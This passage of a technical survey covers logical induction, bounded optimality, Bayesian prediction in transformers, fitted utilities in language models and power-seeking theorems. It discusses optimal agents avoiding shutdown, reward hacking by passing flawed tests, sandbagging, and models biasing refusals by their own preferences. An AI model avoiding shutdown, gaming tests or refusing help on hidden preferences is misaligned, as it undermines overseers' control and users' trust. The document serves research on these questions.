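The trader *exploits* the market if its gains have no upper limit but its losses do, across all days and all worlds that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader exploits, where "efficiently computable" means that the trader can work out its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The bookmaker who computes one distant digit can still win a dollar, but no efficient method can win an unlimited amount while risking only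 a limited one.

A trader can profit without knowing what a sentence means. If $\phi$ and its negation both cost 40 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and receive \$1 in every world. If the price of a conjecture kept swinging between 30 and 70 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, earning 40 cents each time without finding out whether the conjecture is true. So the prices of a logical inductor must converge, unlike the beliefs of the reasoner with the mischievous colleague.

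*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) applies the same reasoning to other patterns that some polynomial-time method can identify. If the prices never came to reflect such a pattern, a trader could use it to exploit the market. For example, if no efficient method predicts distant digits of $\pi$, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large $n$. If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, their prices approach \$1 in step with the list, often long before the deductive process proves them. By contrast, a reasoner only required to be coherent in the limit could give a probability of 100% to each of two incompatible outputs of a program until the program finished.

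Traders must respond continuously to prices. A sentence could, for example, be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above, no price would balance their trades. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, so a stable price exists. Reflective oracles avoid the same paradox by answering at random.

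### What logical induction costs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by constructing one. They list all efficient traders, limit each to various budgets, and combine them into one large trader, in which the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars has weight $2^{-k-b}$. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. On day $n$, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. These limits never add up to more than \$1, so the combined trader can't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader can.

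The algorithm searches by brute force. Suppose the combined trader deals in only 20 sentences and the algorithm tries ten prices for each. That gives $10^{20}$ lists of prices. For each list the algorithm checks about a million assignments of true and false, so a full search for one day needs about $10^{26}$ checks. This total grows exponentially with the number of sentences, and the real search may need much finer prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices, but they call it "abysmal". They intend logical inductors as a theoretical standard, not for practical use.

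Another limit would remain even with a faster implementation. No computable function can give, for every theorem, a day by which its price will be within a given distance of \$1. Such a function could be used to decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do. One would search for a proof of $\phi$ while checking, for smaller and smaller distances, whether its price was still too low after the day the function gave. If $\phi$ has a proof, the search finds it. If it has none, its price converges to something below \$1, so for some small enough distance the check finds that the price is too low.

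A logical inductor also can't do everything the omniscient Bayesian could. If Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true but can't be proved from the chosen axioms, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it never approaches 1, however many cases it checks. No computable process can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every true generalization of this kind.

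Logical induction therefore gives theorists a computable replacement for the omniscient reasoner in their models. It does not produce an agent, because the algorithm cannot focus its computation on the sentences that matter for a decision or weigh the benefit of further reasoning against the computation it requires.

### The best program for a given machine

In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that includes the cost of thought. Given a machine $M$, a class of environments $E$ and a measure of performance $V$, a program is *bounded optimal* if it does at least as well as any other program that the machine can run:

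$$\ell^*=\arg\max_{\ell\in\mathcal L_M}V(\ell,M,E).$$

Here $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that fit on $M$. Performance includes the effects of delay, so a program that finds a perfect chess move after its time has run out loses to one that finds a decent move in time.

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 options whose values are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and each option it examines subtracts 0.01 from its score. The best of $k$ examined options has an expected value of $k/(k+1)$, so the agent's expected score is about −0.01 if it examines all 100 and 0.81 if it examines nine. If it stops at the first option worth more than 0.86, its expected score is about 0.86. A program that follows this rule usually misses the best option, but it scores higher on average than a program that examines every option to find the best one.

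Bounded optimality suits trained networks in one respect, because developers fix an architecture, which is in effect the machine, and training searches for parameters that perform well on it. But the definition only describes the best program, and finding that program can be much harder than running it. Russell and Subramanian proposed a weaker standard, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would perform as well as the best program does on the original machine in all sufficiently hard environments. Even this standard assumes a known class of environments and a known measure of performance.

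In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different approach called *bounded inductive rationality*. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and each of its hypotheses recommends an option and promises a certain reward. Roughly, a rational agent in this sense tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations yield the promised rewards.

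Suppose that each day the agent can take 15 cents or a bet that pays \$1 if some distant digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If a hypothesis predicts that the bet will earn 50 cents, the agent tests it, earns about 10 cents on average, and learns to take the 15 cents without needing to compute a digit. It can also face other agents of the same kind, because the definition doesn't require it to be more powerful than its environment. However, it must keep testing forever, which is harmless with small bets but dangerous if one bad choice is irreversible.

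### Efficient induction and cryptography

Neither proposal shows that good general prediction is possible in a reasonable time. The most direct approach would be to restrict Solomonoff's method to programs that finish within a time limit, as Solomonoff himself suggested in 1964. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the time-bounded version $K^t(x)$ is the same length restricted to programs that print $x$ within $t$ steps. $K^t$ is computable, since one can try every short program for $t$ steps, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length.

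Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, prove that a fast method for approximating time-bounded complexity would be enough for fast induction. A method that is fast on average over random strings and never gives a wrong answer would do. Their predictor then works for every source that is a randomized program of $s$ bits and runs in time $t$. Given

$$m\ge O\!\left(\frac{s}{\varepsilon^{2}\delta}\right)$$

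rounds of data, its prediction is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true probabilities in all but a fraction $\delta$ of cases. The distance is the half-sum of probability gaps used earlier to compare two policies. For a source of 1,000 bits with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this comes to about a million rounds, apart from a constant factor.

The predictor uses the early part of the data as advice and extrapolates the later part with short, fast programs that can read it. This helps it avoid *computationally deep* strings, which have a short description but take a very long time to compute from it.

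The running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $t^{1/\delta}$. If $\delta$ is fixed, this is polynomial in $t$, but with $\delta=0.1$, $t^{1/\delta}$ is $t^{10}$, which is $10^{30}$ for a source that runs for only 1,000 steps.

A larger obstacle is that the assumption conflicts with modern cryptography. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and ordinary encryption depends on such functions. Hirahara and Nanashima explain that efficient induction is possible on average exactly when no one-way functions exist. If they do exist, a short program can stretch a random 256-bit key into a sequence that no efficient predictor can tell from coin flips. If the program is 2,000 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most about 2,256 bits on the whole sequence, because the program and key together describe it. An efficient predictor loses about a million bits on the first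 million symbols.

If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no trained network can be an efficient universal predictor, even approximately and even for data from fast, simple programs. The success of networks on text must then depend on some special property of text, which, as Kosoy conceded, nobody has described mathematically.

### Why a guarantee needs a rate

Many theorems about learning state only that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. Kosoy and Pathak point out that without a rate, this guarantee means little even when the learner also runs in polynomial time, because of a device known as *Pitt's delaying trick*. A slow learner can postpone its long computation until it has so much data that the running time counts as polynomial in the amount of data.

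Suppose a learner needs $2^n$ steps to process $n$ observations, after which its average regret is $1/\sqrt n$ per round. At round $T$ the delayed version uses only the first $\log_2T$ observations. Processing them takes $2^{\log_2T}=T$ steps, which is certainly polynomial in $T$. Its regret per round is about $1/\sqrt{\log_2T}$, which still tends to zero:

| Rounds | Original learner | Delayed learner |
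|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| A million | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| A billion | 0.00003 | 0.18 |

The delayed learner now runs in polynomial time and has the same kind of guarantee as before, but it is useless because it needs $2^{10{,}000}$ rounds to bring its average regret down to 0.01.

Kosoy and Pathak therefore require regret to be at most $T^{1-\alpha}$ times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed $\alpha>0$. Their robust bandit learner achieves this with $\alpha=1/2$, up to logarithmic factors, while the delayed learner fails for every $\alpha$. Limits on computation matter under this stricter requirement. For example, slight extensions of the robust bandit game are NP-hard.

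The trick is a reason to be cautious about any purely asymptotic result, including the convergence of logical inductors and Leike's theorem about Thompson sampling. Such results show that success is possible in principle, but not that a system will succeed within its lifetime or a developer's budget.

### Feasible programs that training misses

Gradient descent may fail to find even a fast, exact method. Suppose each example is a list of 100 random bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in a fixed, hidden subset of positions is odd or even. There are $2^{100}$ possible subsets. But each example gives one linear equation about the subset, so slightly more than 100 examples usually determine it, and a computer can solve the equations in a fraction of a second.

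A modest network can represent the correct rule, but Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that gradient descent fails on such problems. The gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is the true one, so it gives almost no information about which parameters to change.

Whether training finds a good approximation to Bayesian reasoning is therefore a question for experiment. There is a general reason to expect some success. Suppose experimenters repeatedly pick a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flip it, and train a network to predict the next flip. After three heads in a row, an exact Bayesian gives heads a probability of 4/5. If the network gives it a probability of $p$, its expected loss is

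$$-0.8\ln p-0.2\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.8$. The minimum is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.54 at $p=0.9$. The same holds after every other history, so a network that reaches the lowest possible loss must predict exactly as the Bayesian does. Nobody has to program a prior, because the mixture of coins in the training data takes its place.

### Experiments with a known optimum

In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to Solomonoff's predictor. They generated random programs for a universal machine and trained several kinds of network on the outputs, including transformers, the type behind today's language models. Larger networks predicted better, and training on program outputs also helped with other kinds of sequence. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions for comparison, so the cleaner tests used simpler sources for which the exact Bayesian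 predictor is known, and the best networks came close to that predictor.

Also in 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from a device with a few hidden states, then looked inside the networks. An exact Bayesian keeps track of a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Suppose there are three hidden states, equally likely at first, in which the device prints a 1 with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. After a single 1, the belief state is 60%, 33% and 7%, before accounting for any change in the hidden state.

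Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for some devices the points for all possible histories form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle reproduced this fractal. In another device, some belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network's activations also distinguished these states, so the network had learned more about the source than it needed to predict the next symbol.

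Later work found that transformers depart systematically from exact Bayesian updating. A Bayesian updates one symbol at a time, while a transformer's attention layers combine information from all earlier symbols in parallel. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, including Shai, showed that a single-layer transformer performs a restricted form of the Bayesian update. They predicted its distorted version of the triangle by adding the limits of attention to the equations for optimal prediction. Further layers refined the result.

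A network can also match the wrong Bayesian predictor. Suppose training uses only two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. One predictor has a prior over only these two probabilities, and another has a prior over every probability from 0 to 1. After 100 flips of the 0.8 coin, both usually give heads a probability close to 0.8, so a test on the training coins barely distinguishes them. But if a new coin lands heads in 55 of 100 flips, the first predictor gives heads a probability of 0.8, while the second gives 0.55.

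In 2025, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues studied transformers trained on mixtures of tasks. They modelled a network's behaviour as a weighted average of two predictors, one that knows only the training tasks and one that knows the wider family they come from. Each predictor's weight depended on how well it fit the data and how complicated it was. The model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. A description of a network as "approximately Bayesian" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prior, which can change as training continues.

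### Martingale tests of language models

Nobody knows the source of a deployed language model's training text well enough to compute the optimum. In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes therefore tested whether a model's predictions form a *martingale*, meaning that the present prediction equals the average of the prediction one step later. Any Bayesian's predictions should have this property if the order of the data does not matter.

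Suppose a Bayesian who considers every coin bias equally likely has seen 6 heads in 10 flips. The probability of another head is 7/12, or 0.583. It becomes 8/13 after a head and 7/13 after a tail, so the average is

$$\frac7{12}\cdot\frac8{13}+\frac5{12}\cdot\frac7{13}=\frac7{12}.$$

If a language model also starts at 0.583 but moves to 0.70 after a head and 0.54 after a tail, its average next prediction, weighted by its own starting probabilities, is 0.63. For data of this kind, any Bayesian's average would equal its starting prediction.

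Falck, Wang and Holmes let several language models continue sequences of simple random data and checked whether the models' predictions drifted. They found violations of the martingale property, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's should. They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian in these models.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that the order of the flips does not matter. Any model that gives a probability to each next token defines consistent probabilities for every sequence, so its forecast of flip 12 before seeing flip 11 always equals its expected forecast after seeing it. A drift appears only because the model gives flips 11 and 12 different probabilities. A Bayesian who suspected that flips come in streaks could do the same. The test therefore shows that the models did not treat the flips as interchangeable,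 even when they should have. Passing it would not show much either, since a Bayesian with an absurd prior would also pass.

### From synthetic data to deployed models

Experiments on synthetic data are good evidence that gradient descent can produce a nearly Bayesian predictor when the source is simple, the training data are plentiful and the test data come from the same source. It would have been reasonable to doubt this before such experiments. The experiments also show that exact belief states are sometimes present inside a network, where researchers can look for them.

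They are much weaker evidence about a deployed language model. Its training text comes from people, whose hidden states include their knowledge and intentions, and nobody can list those states or compute the correct belief about them. The small transformers were trained on many samples from a simple source, while a user's request may resemble nothing in the training text. In that case, as with the new coin, the prediction depends on the prior the network has in effect acquired. Further training with rewards also changes the target, because the model can then raise its score without matching the probabilities of the original text.

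A network with perfect belief states could still choose actions badly, or choose them well for a purpose nobody intended. Researchers could test whether its choices depend on its beliefs by changing its internal belief state and checking whether its actions change as a theorem about Bayesian agents predicts. On small problems with known answers, they can compare its actions with the optimal ones exactly, but nobody yet has an optimum to compare with for an agent that writes software or runs a server.

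## Explicit utility functions

An agent's beliefs, even if accurate, don't determine what it should do. Two commuters who agree about every bus may still choose differently if one wants to arrive early and the other wants to stay dry. AIXI's formula ranks actions by their expected total reward, and most theorems about ideal agents also assume the agent has a utility function. Nobody gives a trained network a utility function, and whether it has one anyway depends on what the term means. Researchers use it for three different things.

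### Three meanings of the term

A *written objective* is a function that a designer puts into an agent, which computes it and picks the actions that score best. A route planner that adds up minutes and returns the fastest route has a written objective, and so does AIXI.

A *choice summary* is a function that an observer fits to an agent's choices. The agent need not compute it. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a summary exists. They considered preferences among *lotteries*, each of which gives certain outcomes with stated probabilities. In the usual modern form, the theorem has four conditions:

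- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

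If all four hold, there is a function $U$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, $\sum_i p_i\,U(o_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $o_i$. Only the zero point and the unit of $U$ are arbitrary.

Suppose a woman prefers a week at the beach to a week in the city, and a week in the city to a week at home. Let $U$ be 1 for the beach and 0 for home. If she finds the city as good as a 60% chance of the beach and a 40% chance of home, its utility is 0.6. Under the theorem, we can use these utilities to predict choices she has not yet faced. For example, she should prefer an even chance of the city or home, worth 0.3, to a 25% chance of the beach and a 75% chance of home, worth 0.25. If she doesn't, her preferences violate at least one of the theorem's conditions.

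A choice summary is informative only if the observer restricts what counts as an outcome. For any deterministic policy, we can define a utility function that adds $2^{-t}$ for each step $t$ at which the agent takes the action the policy would choose. The policy maximizes this function even if it only switches a lamp on and off. Saying that an agent maximizes some function of its whole history therefore rules out nothing, unlike the statement about beaches and cities, which could be false.

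An *internal goal* is a system's internal representation of some outcome, where the representation drives the system's actions. If the representation changed, the actions would change to suit it, even in unfamiliar situations. For example, a traveller who wants to reach the sea will look for a train when the road is closed. Such a goal does not have to assign a number to every outcome or satisfy the four conditions.

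In a traditional chess program, one function can play all three roles: the programmer wrote it to score positions, the program's moves fit it, and editing it changes the moves. A function can also play only one of these roles. An observer could describe a ball rolling down a hillside as preferring low ground, but nobody wrote an objective into the ball, and it contains no representation of the valley.

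### What reward does in training

The reward used to train a network is by default none of these three things. A developer does write it down, but as part of the training algorithm and not of the network. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and gives the first a probability of $p$. If it produces the first answer and the reward is $r$, the simplest form of reinforcement learning changes the log-odds of that answer, $\theta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by

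$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,r\,(1-p),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $p=0.6$, $\eta=0.5$ and a reward of 1, the probability rises to about 0.65. With a reward of 0 it stays where it was. The reward only determines how far the parameters move, and the finished network need not contain any formula for computing it.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) likewise note in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that reward affects how a network generalizes but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in situations unlike its training.

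The reward function also doesn't have to match the network's choices or its internal goals, if it has any. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing code that passes a set of tests. If the tests are sound, a model that aims to write correct code would earn this reward, and so would a model that aims to pass tests. The two behave differently when a test contains a mistake, because correct code then fails and only wrong code passes. If no such case occurred in training, the rewards could not have favoured one goal over the other. A third model might earn the same reward through thousands of separate habits with no unifying goal.

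Some networks may still come to pursue reward itself, but evidence for this would have to come from studying those networks, because training a network with rewards does not imply that it pursues reward.

### AIXI with other utility functions

AIXI's goal is always to maximize a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace this sum with a much wider class of utility functions. One of their reasons is safety, since an agent that maximizes reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. Their agent follows the policy

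$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\int u(h)\,dP^\pi(h),$$

where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, $u(h)$ is its utility, and $P^\pi$ gives the agent's probabilities for histories if it follows policy $\pi$.

The function $u$ must be *continuous*, which means two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once and receives $1-1/t$ for pressing it at step $t$. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

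The designer also has to decide what happens when a hypothesis stops making predictions, as some of the programs in AIXI's prior do. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is then worth 1, while always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3 if the end of the interaction means the agent's death.

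Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the end could instead mean that the hypothesis makes no prediction about what follows. The agent can then assume the worst, as in the infra-Bayesian approach. The worst reward in this environment is 1 per step, so always taking action 2 has a value of 4/3 and becomes the better policy. They do not claim that ignorance alone justifies this pessimism.

This work removes the assumption that goals are sums of rewards, but it still takes $u$ as given and offers no way to find $u$ for a system that wasn't designed around a utility function. It also allows utility functions that reward a policy for matching itself. A suitable $u$ therefore exists for any deterministic policy a network might have, but knowing this does not help predict what the network will do.

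### Utilities fitted to language models

Experiments can test whether a language model has an informative choice summary. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and required each model to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

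To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly, with its own mean and variance. Let $d$ be the mean for outcome $x$ minus the mean for outcome $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their two variances. A model should then choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For example, if the mean for $x$ is 1 higher than the mean for $y$ and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

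The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model answered at random.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility that the model's choices implied for a lottery was closer to the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that the two are equal when its four conditions hold, but the experiment did not test each condition separately.

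Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. OpenAI presumably did not intend this, which suggests that training can produce a consistent ranking that nobody chose.

A language model can rank outcomes consistently without having the higher-ranked ones as goals. Its answers about which of two cities is larger would also fit a single scale, but they would not show that it wants cities to grow. The model may answer questions about preferences similarly, by applying a stable idea of which outcome sounds better.

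Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's activations, to recover the utilities. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The activations therefore contain information about the utilities, just as they might contain the population of a city, but a probe cannot show whether the network uses that information to decide what to do.

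In a test closer to ordinary use, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This extends the result from choosing "A" or "B" to answering in free text, though the questions are still about what the models prefer.

Choices under uncertainty are harder to summarize because they depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues separate the two by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then finding the losses for each kind of error that best explain the decisions. Suppose a model puts the chance of an illness at 20% and recommends treatment. If it is minimizing expected loss, the loss from a missed illness must be at least four times the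 loss from an unnecessary treatment. If it advises against the same treatment at 30%, the ratio must be at most 7/3, so no single pair of losses explains both decisions.

A summary of a model's preferences that fits one kind of choice may not fit another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from questionnaires with those inferred from strategic games. The models placed more weight on a partner's payoff in the questionnaires than in the games. The weight on the environment was high for every model in the questionnaires and much lower in the games. Predicting the games from the questionnaires would therefore have overestimated the models' generosity.

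### Whether preferences motivate a model

If fitted utilities reflect an internal goal, a model should try harder when success brings an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven language models. They first fitted utilities in four areas: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

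*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, reports that these rankings also included some troubling preferences. The models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more highly than Christians.

Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes, and read each pair in both orders.

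The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the first-named version won, with a 95% confidence interval. The last three rows come from further experiments on the same tasks.

| Versions compared | Win rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct request for effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
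| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the essays, although the models clearly wrote better when a prompt asked them to. Zhou and Ackerman tested other explanations and found that a larger utility gap between the two outcomes did not increase the win rate, and that letting the models reason before writing did not help. The models were not already doing their best either, because their entries for preferred outcomes were no better than their ordinary entries, which a request for effort easily improved.

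A small effect is still possible, because the interval for preferred outcomes includes a win rate of 53%. The judges were language models, and requests for effort made entries longer, by about 66 words for the incident reports, so some of the 76.8% may reflect the judges' bias toward longer answers. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and they accept that preferences might affect behaviour in settings they did not try, such as deployment.

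A model might also ignore the sponsor because the offer is obviously fictional, though the harmful outcomes were just as fictional and did lower the quality of the writing. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers probably train models to reject, so this result may reflect a trained aversion to particular requests, but it at least shows that a promised consequence can affect how well a model writes.

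In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a closer connection between preferences and actions. They asked five advanced language models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations, then observed the models' behavior in separate conversations. Rankings from the pairwise questions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models gave directly (1 would be perfect agreement). The models could also list the recipients almost perfectly in alphabetical order, which confirms that they can rank consistently by a criterion unrelated to their preferences.

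All five models tended to recommend donating to the recipients that the models themselves preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These high correlations are unsurprising, because asking which charity deserves a donation is nearly the same as asking which one the model prefers. The models' refusals are more informative. They refused to give advice more often when it involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, even though nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

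The models' reasons for refusing also varied by recipient. For the best-liked recipients, three of the models almost always explained that donating is a personal decision. For the least-liked, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time and more often said that they had to remain neutral. A user who received one of these refusals could not tell that the model's preferences had made it more likely.

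Slama and colleagues also told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The largest effect was an increase in accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%. Preferences had no detectable effect on harder tasks that required tools. However, each model worked for only ten recipients, which is too few to detect a small effect.

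These results are correlations, so they do not show that the preferences caused the behaviour. A bad reputation in the training text could lower a charity's rank and separately make a model reluctant to discuss it. Training models to be helpful may also keep their preferences from affecting their work. If so, preferences might matter more in a model with weaker helpfulness training. Slama and colleagues tried to keep the models from reasoning at length, and they state that they did not directly measure *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance).

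The two experiments are compatible. A model's preferences seem to influence which option it recommends or agrees to discuss, but they have little or no effect on how well it does an assigned task. A theorem about utility-maximizing agents usually requires preferences to affect both, because it assumes that the agent will take whatever steps are necessary to reach the preferred outcome, including steps unlike answering a question about preferences. For current language models, the evidence supports using a utility function to summarize choices over a limited range of questions much better than it supports treating that function as an internal goal.

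### A theorem about seeking power

Researchers have tried to draw conclusions about AI behaviour without knowing an agent's utility function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what is optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. They were motivated by an older idea that some things, such as money or staying alive, are useful for almost any goal.

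Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to an end state, A. Right leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three end states, B, C and D. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches and maximizes long-run average reward, so it goes to whichever of the four has the highest reward.

If the four rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and all 24 rankings of the end states are equally likely. A comes first in six of them, and in the other 18 the best end state is on the right. The optimal policy therefore goes right with probability $18/24=3/4$.

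The result depends on how much the agent values future rewards. If it valued only the reward in the next state, it would compare A with the junction. With independent rewards for all states, it would go right half the time.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

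$R$ is a reward function drawn at random, $V^*_R$ is the total reward of the best policy for it, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each step relative to the one before. We subtract $R(s)$ because the agent cannot affect the reward of the state it is already in. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, so going right seeks power in this sense.

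The general theorem in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" does not require rewards to be independent across states. It applies to the set of reward functions made by shuffling any one function's values among the states in every possible way. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these functions as the second. Many environments in which someone can switch the agent off have this structure, because being off is a single end state, while staying on leaves many end states reachable.

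### Why the count is not a forecast

The 3/4 figure is a share of reward functions. It would be the probability that a trained network goes right only if developers picked reward functions at random and training always produced an optimal agent for that function. Neither is true. A developer who wants the agent to end in A will give A the highest reward, and the optimal policy will then always go left. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work.

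The count also depends on how someone divides the world into states. Suppose A stands for "switched off", and a more detailed description distinguishes nine parking bays in which a robot can be off. If each bay has an independent reward, nine of the twelve end states are on the left, and the probability of going right falls from 3/4 to 1/4, even though the robot and its surroundings haven't changed. Similarly, if B, C and D are so alike that they always have the same reward, the agent effectively compares two options and goes right half the time.

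The independence of rewards is therefore a substantial assumption about which goals are likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that theorems with strong assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the general claim that power helps with a wide range of goals. It also argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That condition is much stronger than having three options instead of one.

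### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli remove the assumption that the agent is optimal. In their Pac-Man example, the game can end with the player dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Suppose the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, so that dying is best. Swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's makes survival best. Of the six ways to assign the three numbers, dying is best in two and eating a fruit is best in four.

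The same count can hold for agents that often make mistakes. Let $f(B\mid\theta)$ be the probability that a decision-maker with setting $\theta$ ends in the set of outcomes $B$. The setting might be a utility function or the reward function used in training. The decision-maker is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if, whenever a setting favours $A$, there are $n$ ways of shuffling it that each favour $B$, and no two shuffles lead to the same new setting. Turner and Tadepalli prove that among all shuffled versions of any setting,

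$$\#\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\;\ge\;n\cdot\#\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')<f(A\mid\theta')\}.$$

The proof is a matter of counting, since each setting that favours $A$ comes with $n$ different settings that favour $B$.

In the world with four end states, suppose an agent reaches its best end state 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It goes left with probability 0.7 if A is best, and right with probability 0.9 if any other state is best. It is therefore more likely to go right for 18 of the 24 rankings, as the optimal agent is.

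The result applies even to agents with no goals. A decision-maker that picks one of the four end states at random goes right three quarters of the time, whatever the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli count this as a tendency to seek power because going right leads to the state with more options. But such an agent would not resist someone who blocked its way, whereas people fear that advanced AI would.

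For a trained network, retargetability is a property of the whole training process. It requires that when developers swap the rewards of two outcomes, training produces a network that swaps its behaviour accordingly. Training may fail to do this if D is behind a locked door that the network never opens in training, because the network then never receives D's reward, however high it is. An agent that always goes left regardless of reward is also not retargetable.

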